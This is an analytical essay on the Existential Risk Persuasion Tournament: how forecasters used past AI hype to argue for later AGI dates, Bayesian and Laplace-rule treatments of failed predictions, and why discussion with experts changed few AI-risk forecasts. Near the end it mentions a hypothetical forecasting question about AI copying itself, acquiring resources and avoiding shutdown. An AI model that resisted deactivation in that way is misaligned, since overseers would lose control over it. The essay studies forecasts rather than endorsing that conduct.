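Several forecasts of when AGI would arrive had also moved earlier. According to team 341, the Metaculus date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years earlier during 2022, after systems such as DeepMind's Gato, which handled many different kinds of task, surprised observers. Metaculus's date for a stronger form had moved about 15 years earlier in recent months, to 2042. Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040.

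The team's other example was weaker than it looked. The team wrote that the timeline in a survey of AI researchers had shortened by about eight years since 2016. The researchers' median was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 45 years away, and 2059 in the 2022 survey, 37 years away. Six of the eight years came from the time that passed between the surveys, and only two came from the change in the predicted date. Even so, the change doesn't fit the joke that AI always stays the same distance in the future. If AI had stayed 45 years away, the 2022 median would have been 2067.

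A sceptic could answer that shifting forecasts are only opinions and that the Metaculus users had been carried away by the latest models. Team 341's rationales include points that support both this reply and the argument it answers. Hadshar also notes that the team labelled its remark about text and image models exceeding most people's expectations as an argument for lower forecasts, when it plainly supports higher ones.

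Team 339 wrote on question 4 that AI research had been "massively successful over the past several decades" and that there were no clear signs of a slowdown. It did not mention predictions, whereas members of team 341 described the same history as 75 years of predictions that had not come true. Both accounts can be accurate, because a field can advance quickly and still fall short of what its most hopeful members promised.

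The frankest doubt about low forecasts came from team 336, whose rationale on question 51 also dismissed earlier bold claims. The team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". They thought more computing power and data would probably not be enough to overcome every obstacle, but they gave a fair amount of probability to the possibility that it would. They also pointed out that Bostrom could affirm AGI this century even if developers had not overcome all the obstacles.

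### The shorter-run questions

All the remarks in the table come from questions 4, 44 and 51, which concern events that may be decades away. Two other posts cover the computing questions. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the teams' reasoning about training costs (question 46) and algorithmic efficiency (question 48), and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* adds their reasoning about the price of processing power (question 47). No team in either post argues from failed predictions about AI. Team 340 comes closest to complaining about hype when it suggests, on question 46, that researchers had been "showing off" with their recent spending.

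The teams did use history in these rationales, but in the form of measured trends. Question 48 asked how much less computation it would take to train an image classifier to a fixed standard. By 2019, the computation needed had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Team 337 thought that such a rate was hard to sustain and usually reverted to the mean, but added that the technology was young enough for rapid improvement to continue. Team 339 could not decide between stagnation and further exponential growth, and concluded that "Base rate thinking does not help much with this question".

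Team 336 observed that hardware performance per dollar had recently improved more slowly than its long-run trend, and that the older pace, a tenfold gain every four or eight years, could return. A forecaster who habitually preferred long records to recent ones would therefore have expected faster progress on question 47, which covered hardware prices, but slower progress on question 44.

None of the four posts quotes a rationale on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY or the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the published quotations provide no direct evidence that anyone lowered a benchmark forecast because earlier AI predictions had failed.

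### The forecasts that went with the argument

The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, 14 years later than the experts'. They also gave lower probabilities that Bostrom would affirm AGI, and the gap was widest in the middle of the century:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI, median | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Date of advanced AI, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
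| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070, later survey | 13% | 25% | 20% |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so their results could easily have been different with five other experts. The later survey had 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts.

Hadshar gives the fourth condition for advanced AI as learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, and does not mention assembling a model car. Teams 336 and 338 both discussed the game, so they were evidently answering this version. This test is easier than the one in the stronger of Metaculus's two AGI questions. When the XPT closed, the Metaculus median for the harder test was 2040, and the superforecasters expected the easier one to be met 20 years later than that. The question's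 wording gave them some reason, unrelated to hype, to expect a later date. Team 336 noted that nobody was likely to build a system for exactly these four tasks, so the world might have to wait for a much more capable one that happened to be able to do them all.

Team 337's rationale on question 51 comes closest to connecting the past-hype argument with particular numbers. The team used its remark about wildly optimistic predictions to support forecasts of close to 0% by 2030, between 15% and 40% by 2050, and around 70% by 2100. These are near the superforecasters' medians for all three years. Some participants gave very different forecasts. An argument from team 344 accompanied forecasts of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050.

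Forecasters with numbers like team 337's used past failures mainly as a reason to expect AGI later, and most of them still expected it this century. The superforecasters' medians imply the same. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would have affirmed AGI by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. If these medians are treated as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI arriving between 2050 and 2100, given that it had not arrived by 2050, was 54.3/79.5, or about 68%. Someone who thought AGI would never arrive would not give it such odds. Some of team 337's optimists on the extinction question went further than these forecasts and doubted that AI would ever reach AGI.

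Superforecasters were much more sceptical in the survey after the tournament. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, whereas a straight line between their tournament medians for 2050 and 2100 would put the chance of Bostrom affirming that AGI exists at about 42% by 2070. The survey's more demanding definition of AGI probably explains part of the gap. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it.

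The superforecasters' answers also varied with the form of the question. About 26% of them gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, a deadline only two years later. They also forecast whether there would be a year in which the world economy was at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. Their median probability was 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, although the probability can't be lower for the later date. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, with medians of 16% and 10%.

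## How far a record of failed predictions should lower a forecast

Several XPT teams treated the failure of earlier AI predictions as a reason to forecast lower probabilities or later dates. Two facts could support this reasoning. Enthusiasts had often wrongly announced that AGI was close, which is evidence about how reliable their announcements are. Researchers had also worked for decades without producing AGI, which is evidence about how hard it is to build. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how far each fact should lower a forecast.

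### What a discredited announcement is worth

Suppose that a forecaster, before hearing what anyone else thinks, gives a 10% chance that AGI is near. This starting figure is called the prior. Enthusiasts then announce that AGI is near. They are excitable, and would announce it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. With these invented numbers, the revised probability is:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11%

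The announcement barely matters, because the forecaster would probably have heard it either way. Silence from the enthusiasts would have been more informative, and the same rule would then give about 5%.

A second forecaster has the same prior but trusts the enthusiasts more, putting the probability that they would raise a false alarm at only 0.2. Their announcement raises this forecaster's estimate to 33%. Reading about the failed predictions of the 1960s would be a good reason to raise the false-alarm probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and the forecast should then fall from 33% to 11%. The past-hype argument can therefore justify a large cut for someone who has been relying on enthusiasts, but only down to about the prior. The forecast should fall below 10% only if announcements are more common when AGI is far away than when it is near. No forecaster suggests in the published rationales that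 enthusiasts would make fewer announcements as AGI approached.

History shows how often people announced AGI when it was not near, but nobody has observed how often they announce it when it is near. The missing probability makes little difference here. With a false-alarm probability of 0.8, an announcement would raise the forecast only to 12%, even if enthusiasts were certain to make one when AGI was near.

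Philosophers discuss a similar problem called "unwelcome epistemic company", which is finding that unreliable or disreputable people share one's belief. Piovarchy's *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company* distinguishes unreliable people, whose answers have little connection with the truth, from anti-reliable people, whose answers tend to be the opposite of the truth. Anti-reliable people would be useful, since one could believe the reverse of what they said, but they are very rare and easy to confuse with people who are merely ignorant. Someone who knows nothing about a subject will get nearly every open question wrong, but about half of the true-or-false questions right. "In what year will AGI arrive?" is an open question, so people who were only guessing would nearly always name the wrong year. Those failures would not show that they were wrong about whether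 AGI would arrive by 2050.

Yudkowsky, whose record team 342 criticised, has made a similar point about flying saucers. In a passage quoted in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, he argues that the many embarrassing believers cannot be evidence against aliens, unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. Blanchard, by contrast, thinks in *The problem of unwelcome epistemic company* that an unreliable person's agreement may be some evidence that a belief is false, depending partly on how unreliable the person is.

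According to Levy's *When Is Company Unwelcome?* (2020), Blanchard also holds that such company sometimes provides higher-order evidence, or evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning. This idea fits AI better. Someone who expected AGI soon in 2022 could reasonably have wondered whether they were affected by the same excitement that had misled Herbert Simon, and rechecked their reasons. But this gives a sceptic no reason to become more sceptical.

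### Counting the years without AGI

The long absence of AGI can lower a forecast even if nobody had ever predicted when AGI would arrive. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from past trials. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applies this rule to AGI and explains why the resulting probability is too high.

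The rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. After N failures, the probability that the next trial also fails is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Davidson starts the count in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most histories treat as the beginning of the field. By 2022 there had been 66 failures, so the chance of another was 67/68. The chance that the next n years would all fail is:

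67/68 × 68/69 × … × (66 + n)/(67 + n) = 67/(67 + n)

The chance of at least one success within n years is therefore n/(67 + n). This gives about 11% by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 54% by 2100.

The superforecasters' median probabilities that Bostrom would affirm AGI were 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for the same years. These were lower than the estimates from Laplace's rule for the first two dates and much higher for the last. The XPT question had an extra condition, that Bostrom say AGI existed. This condition can only lower the probability, so it does not explain the higher figure for 2100.

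The two sets of numbers also imply opposite patterns over time. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success in any one year falls as failures accumulate, from about 1.5% in the first year after 2022 to 0.7% by 2100. If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's forecast, the average yearly chance rises from 0.13% before 2030 to 1.1% between 2030 and 2050, and 2.3% after that. Counting failed years alone could not produce that rise, so the superforecasters must have expected some change, such as better methods or cheaper computing, to make success more likely later in the century.

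### Starting from a lower chance

Laplace's rule gives the first year of research a 50% chance of producing AGI and the first ten years a 91% chance, which nobody familiar with ambitious research would have believed in 1956. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson corrects this by choosing a much lower probability for the first year. In his preferred version of the model, a first-year probability of 1/X falls to 1/(X + N) after N failures. He chose X by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement. He considered ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build the most relevant comparison. He listed 11 successful cases, with a median completion time of 75 years, but picking successes makes the record look better than it was, so his conservative estimate from this class was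 1/300. He estimated less than 1/130 from developments that transformed work and society, and about 1/170 from notable mathematical conjectures, which had the best data but least resembled AGI.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. The table applies his formula to the position in 2022:

| Chance of success in the first year, 1956 | AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
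|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 11% | 29% | 42% | 54% |
| 1/100 | 5% | 15% | 23% | 32% |
| 1/300 | 2% | 7% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.7% | 3% | 4% | 7% |

The low numbers in the bottom rows come mostly from the starting assumption, because someone who already expected a project to take centuries learns little from several decades of failure. If the first-year chance is 1/300, then 66 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1/366. A forecaster who counted no failures would give AGI an 8.6% chance of arriving within 28 years, and counting all 66 lowers this to 7.1%.

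Davidson therefore concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low forecast. In his model, giving AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 depends mainly on having believed, before AI research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

His final estimates are higher than the calendar-year model alone would give. He also ran versions that counted researchers' working years and increases in computing power as trials. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain disproportionately many trials. He combined the versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

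At least one XPT team knew these results. Hadshar quotes team 341 listing Davidson's estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The team took them from a summary by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had combined them with expert surveys and Cotra's model. Karnofsky's own estimates were higher, at about 50% by 2060 and 67% by 2100.

In a later survey, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which is close to what Davidson's method produces. His definition of AGI, programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost, resembles the survey's. The match doesn't show that superforecasters reasoned as he did. His method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is advancing, which he acknowledges some people consider the most important evidence available. He presents his results as a starting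 point that a forecaster should adjust.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains Davidson's model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, repeated attempts that either succeed or fail. A commenter on the copy posted to LessWrong, an online forum, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave AGI a much lower chance in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. The choice of starting probability matters more than the choice between these models.

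### Predictions and measurements

Forecasters in 2022 could also use measurements of progress, such as the decline in the computation needed to train an image classifier and that summer's jump in the best score on the MATH benchmark. These figures do not depend on the judgment of anyone who had predicted AGI.

Suppose that a jump like the one on MATH has a probability of 0.5 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the jump raises a 10% prior to about 36%. Learning that Kurzweil was wrong about 2019 changes neither the 0.5 nor the 0.1, so it gives no reason to discount the jump. A forecaster might still think 0.1 is too low, but would need a reason based on benchmarks or methods.

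Distrust of the people making claims about AI is some reason to doubt measurements too, because companies choose which results to publicise and test questions can leak into a model's training data. These problems are reasons to check the particular result. Enthusiasts may also be too ready to predict that a trend will continue and that it will lead to AGI. Forecasting next year's MATH score requires only the first prediction, so the past-hype argument is less relevant to benchmark questions than to questions about when AGI will arrive.

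### When history does support a discount

Team 343's point about earlier AI methods avoids most of these difficulties because it concerns the methods themselves. If methods that eventually stall also make rapid early gains, rapid gains are weak evidence that a method will succeed. In the MATH example, if the probability of a jump when AGI is far away is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the revised forecast falls from 36% to 12%. If progress is following an S-curve, a few more years of good results would still not establish whether the current methods will succeed.

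However, there have been few earlier methods. Suppose a forecaster counts three once-promising methods that fell short of general intelligence. Laplace's rule, with each method as a trial, gives the current one a 1 in 5 chance of reaching it. With six failures, the chance is 1 in 8. These figures may be too high for the same reason that Laplace's yearly figures were, but they show that a few failed methods are weak evidence against the current one. They also leave out any later method, which could succeed even if the current one fails.

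One reason to expect enthusiasts' dates to remain too early is that researchers and companies that need funding benefit from promising results soon. This supports pushing back an announced date, but it doesn't establish by how much. If a builder's jobs have always taken twice as long as promised, the customer can double the next estimate. That correction relies on finished jobs, and no AGI project has ever finished. In the nearest test, which covered narrower tasks, Alexander found that making every timeline in the 2016 survey of AI researchers 1.5 times as long would have made the survey less accurate.

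### Choosing and counting the cases

Deciding whether the AI of 2022 belongs with those stalled methods is an example of the reference class problem, which arises because any event belongs to many classes with different success rates. AGI, for example, is a technology that scientists are trying to build, an unsolved problem in computer science and something that enthusiasts have repeatedly predicted. Alan Hájek, a philosopher who also reviewed Davidson's report, argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major account of what probability means, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, so forecasters cannot avoid it by calling their numbers personal judgments.

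Even within Davidson's model, the choice of starting date can greatly change the forecast. With a first-year chance of 1/100, starting the count in 2000 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and starting in 1956 gives 8.9%. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent thought as a system of symbols, gives 3.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.22%. Davidson considers this figure misleading, because a year of ancient history contained far less technological progress than a modern one. But deciding how much an ancient year should count requires a view about what drives progress, which has to come from something other than the list of failures.

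Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. If they are right, these methods cannot solve it for a forecast of AGI's arrival, which is a single case.

Forecasters often call reasoning from past cases, rather than from the details of the current one, the "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complains that the term now covers too many practices. It originally meant computing how often an outcome had occurred in a set of similar cases. People later applied it to extrapolating trends, deferring to surveys, distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction, and adjusting a number by intuition to correct for a suspected bias. Kokotajlo thinks all of these can be useful, but that the later ones gain credibility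 from sharing a name with the original method. In his example of an intuitive correction, a forecaster feels that things take longer than people expect and doubles the estimated time, while admitting that data would be better. This resembles the argument from past hype.

By this standard, most of the XPT teams' remarks about hype were intuitive corrections. In the quoted passages, no team counted the earlier predictions that had failed or explained how far that record should move a forecast. A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay objected that the outside view is still a useful idea even if people misuse the term, and suggested asking them what they mean by it. Kokotajlo found this sensible but still preferred his stronger advice. Under either approach, a forecaster who cites past hype should be able to say which cases they counted.

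Memory is a poor way to collect those cases because people retell the boldest failures, including the *Life* quotation that Minsky denied, more often than Shannon's doubts. They could compile an equally striking list of forecasts that were too skeptical, and neither list would show which kind of mistake is more common. The skeptical list would include the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Within about a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

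Forecasters can also overestimate how many independent failures a record contains. If n forecasts have an average correlation of r, their average is about as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, the 18 forecasts that Muehlhauser traced to one group of futurists would be about as informative as two independent ones. The founders' predictions of the 1960s also overlapped. Many relied on the belief that programs able to solve puzzles by manipulating symbols would extend to the rest of human thought, so several predictions failed when that belief proved wrong.

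The 20 years that Simon allowed in his 1960 prediction are already among the 66 years without AGI that Laplace's rule counts as failures, and they would be even if he had predicted nothing. A forecaster who lowers the chance of AGI for those 66 years and again because Simon's deadline passed has counted the same evidence twice. His mistake is still a reason to trust similar announcements less.

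## Why discussion with experts changed few forecasts

By the end of the XPT, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives these figures as the starting point for a second study, which FRI ran in spring 2023 to find out why the two groups' forecasts had stayed so far apart.

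Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the other causes of extinction, but the gap was widest for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates of 9% for superforecasters and 20% for experts for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The experts' median was about twice as high for that question and nearly six times as high for an AI catastrophe.

FRI's full report on the tournament, Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), found that discussion hardly narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. It left open why the experts' much higher estimates had not moved the superforecasters, and why participants offered a reward for persuading one another still disagreed after exchanging millions of words. Some forecasts on other questions did change; for example, experts lowered theirs for spending on AI training.

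Karger and colleagues suggested in 2025 that participants behaved more like people looking for support for what they already believed than like people weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the lack of movement would be puzzling, because learning that a well-informed person disagrees is itself evidence. They think participants also feared embarrassment less as the questions moved further into the future. They report that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

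That evidence is about the believers, so it may explain why some experts kept their high estimates, but it doesn't show why superforecasters kept their low ones. The superforecasters could have reasoned carefully and still kept their low estimates because they distrusted AI's past promises.

### How distrust weakens an argument

To move from 0.38% to 3%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. An argument is weaker evidence when the forecaster expects more false alarms, as is also true of announcements that AGI is near.

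Two hypothetical superforecasters both start at 0.38% and hear arguments that they don't check in detail. The trusting one thinks AI experts would make a convincing argument with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. With these invented numbers, one argument raises the forecast to 1.7%, and a second, independent argument raises it to 7%. The distrustful one remembers decades of convincing stories about AI, so uses 0.8 instead of 0.2. One argument then raises the forecast only to 0.43%, and it would take 18 independent arguments to reach 3%. AI experts would struggle to provide 18, because they have read much of the same work and tend to give the same reasons.

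Someone who checks every step of an argument can judge the reasoning directly, so the speaker's track record should no longer matter. But this takes hours, and XPT participants had many other questions to answer. A forecaster who expects another round of hype has good reason to spend that time on other questions, and so keeps a distrust that only a close look at the argument could remove.

Some superforecasters may also have accounted for experts' views before the tournament began, since arguments for AI risk and surveys of AI researchers had been in print for years. Hearing those views again would have taught them little, so an unchanged forecast doesn't prove that anyone refused to listen. Experts could likewise discount superforecasters' doubts if they thought generalists knew too little about machine learning.

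### What participants remembered

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who expected AI to have large effects, published his recollections of the tournament on his Bayesian Investor Blog in July 2023. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was "the same kind of hype that led to prior disappointments with AI". He didn't find a way to get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed.

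McCluskey partly blamed himself. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, where many people expect advanced AI soon, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people still thought the recent advances were hype, so he arrived without a prepared case against that view. He found the view easy to understand, because somebody who followed AI through news headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with the goal always about 30 years away. He thought industries rarely switch quickly from overstating their progress to understating it, but he believed that the AI industry had done so.

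McCluskey's main success came with a participant who thought that how an AI could understand cause and effect was a deep mystery. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the participant began to imagine that the problem might be solvable. A reader of the tournament's results later objected that Pearl's methods mostly calculate effects once someone has supplied the causal structure, and that learning the structure from raw data remained unsolved. Even so, McCluskey could respond to the participant's doubt because it concerned a particular obstacle, whereas a general suspicion of hype would have given him much less to respond to. He suspected that the participant had other specific doubts that never came up.

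McCluskey was describing other people's motives about nine months after the tournament, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made the sceptics look too cautious. He didn't invent the argument in hindsight, since several teams wrote it down in their 2022 rationales, but the rationales don't show how many superforecasters held it or how firmly. McCluskey guessed that only about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become, and distrust of hype is relevant mainly to that half.

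### Other obstacles to persuasion

Participants remembered several problems unrelated to AI's history. McCluskey hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the experts he met were better informed than politicians or television pundits, but perhaps not by much. FRI did recruit well-published AI researchers from leading universities and companies, along with graduate students and generalists from think tanks. But only about 30 AI experts answered the main AI questions, and about half of all the experts dropped out, so some teams may have discussed AI with hardly any specialists present, leaving their superforecasters without good technical arguments to consider.

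The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction. He doubted that a couple of months was long enough to absorb them among a dozen other questions. McCluskey also complained about the workload. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more of the 59. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. In his experience, the discussion lasted nearly three months but stopped being very useful after a couple of weeks. But Sclmlw, the team 343 member who expected the last 5% of the problem to be the hardest, remembered the best discussions coming in the later stages.

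Damien Laird, another participant, recalled that his team exchanged fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Someone from a different team said that only about a third of its members ever joined the discussion. Another participant saw forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and one that put the number of people who would ever live in the future below 100. A few such answers barely affect a median, but the people who gave them can't have been weighing one another's arguments carefully.

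A biologist who took part as an expert thought that advances in synthetic biology made a catastrophe more likely than superforecasters believed, but failed to convince them, partly because FRI's policy on hazardous information limited what the biologist could say. Superforecasters could therefore resist experts for reasons unrelated to AI hype. The same biologist had little to contribute on AI and went along with what everyone else was predicting.

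The question documents may have influenced some experts' forecasts more than discussion did. The documents mentioned two estimates of AI risk of around 10%, one from Toby Ord and one from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. A participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% thought many people had treated those figures as the highest respectable estimates and hadn't wanted to exceed them.

One sceptic made the opposite complaint to McCluskey's, that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with the serious technical criticism of their position. If so, superforecasters were right to be unimpressed, even without a history of failed predictions. Yet the sceptic and McCluskey agreed that the tournament and its online platform worked well enough when participants disagreed only in degree, but gave them too little room to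 examine a fundamental disagreement about AI.

Lack of time and distrust of the speakers would have reinforced each other, since people who don't have time to examine an argument have to rely more on the reputation of whoever makes it. A longer discussion with better-chosen experts should have reduced both problems.

### A longer discussion in 2023

FRI arranged such a discussion in April and May 2023. It invited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom FRI expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of this "concerned" group.

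Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. This method, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, is called adversarial collaboration.

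The participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" before 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is a little broader than the XPT's, which counted extinction or a population below 5,000.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range before | Range after |
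|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4%–65% | 2.4%–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of something outside the project, that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

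Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error. The spread of forecasts narrowed within both groups, but this alone does not show that the groups were converging. For example, the highest forecast among the sceptics fell from 3% to 2%, which moved it further from the concerned group's position.

The two groups still disagreed when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, a question that did not depend on whether a few people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

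*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), a post by FRI staff, summarised the 2023 study, and readers argued over what it meant that the sceptics had barely changed their forecasts. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT but not in this study, thought it counted against the arguments for high risk, because careful people with no obvious stake had spent many hours on those arguments and remained unconvinced. Alex Lawsen, who had taken part in the study, replied that FRI had chosen these superforecasters because they disagreed, so they were not a fair sample. He also said that their record came from geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several concerned participants had records at least as good.

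Mathers accepted the point about selection but noted that superforecasters in the XPT, whom FRI had not chosen for their views on AI, had not changed their forecasts either. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the sceptics, added that people who start with very low estimates could still have raised them by a few points if closer study had revealed flaws in their reasoning. Both arguments have some force. The second study provides little evidence about how many superforecasters a good discussion would persuade, but it shows that the most sceptical ones could study the case for AI risk at length and keep their estimates far below 1%.

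### Understanding the other side's arguments

One of the four explanations FRI tested for the disagreement was that the groups had not engaged with or understood each other. At the end of the project, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Both groups reported, for example, that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and gave little weight to theories without real examples. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence against the explanation, but note that summarising an argument may not require understanding it deeply.

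Lawsen noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the argument that humanity would survive only if many things went right. Concerned participants accurately reported the sceptics' argument that AI could cause extinction only if many things went wrong.

The omission matters because the two ways of framing the problem can lead to very different numbers. Suppose that extinction requires five steps, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which was the median sceptic's starting forecast. Suppose instead that survival requires five safeguards to hold, each with a 90% chance. The probability of survival is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of extinction. These step probabilities are invented, so neither result is a forecast. But a listener who has only pictured the danger as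 a series of unlikely steps may hear a new argument for AI risk as just another step.

Sceptics cited the surprising speed of recent AI progress as one of the strongest arguments for concern. One sceptic, whom FRI calls Eve, wrote that AI had developed far faster than even fairly recent forecasts had suggested. Sceptics could accept that earlier predictions had been too cautious and still give AI a very small chance of ending civilisation.

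### Whose change of mind would matter

Another explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. FRI looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change participants' forecasts of existential catastrophe. From about 250 ideas, it chose 33 for forecasts that took about ten minutes and four for forecasts that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. FRI then calculated how likely their forecasts implied a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

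FRI scored each question by how much its answer should change a participant's forecast on average, weighting each answer by its probability. In one of FRI's examples, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her forecast to 28%. If it does not, her forecast must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or about 15.7%.

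For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates. That would lower the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 6%, but leave the sceptics' at 0.10%.

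This is the closest the study came to measuring distrust of speakers. If sceptics thought that alignment researchers' opinions tracked the real danger, news that the researchers had become much less worried should have lowered the sceptics' forecasts. The median sceptic treated the news as irrelevant. The concerned group gave superforecasters more credit. Its median forecast was 28% if superforecasters became more worried and about 17% if they did not.

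The result is limited because participants spent no more than ten minutes on these questions, and somebody at 0.10% may not bother to record a slightly lower number. It also doesn't explain the distrust. Sceptics may have been thinking of failed AI predictions, or believed that people who choose to work on a danger are likely to overrate it. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would follow their peers mainly because a trusted person's change of mind suggests there is new evidence, though pressure to agree with one's group could have the same effect.

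Sceptics were more willing to respond to demonstrations. The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance but would raise the forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. Two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise it to 1.3%. The pattern fits people who discount arguments and predictions but accept direct evidence, although they would want a lot of it.

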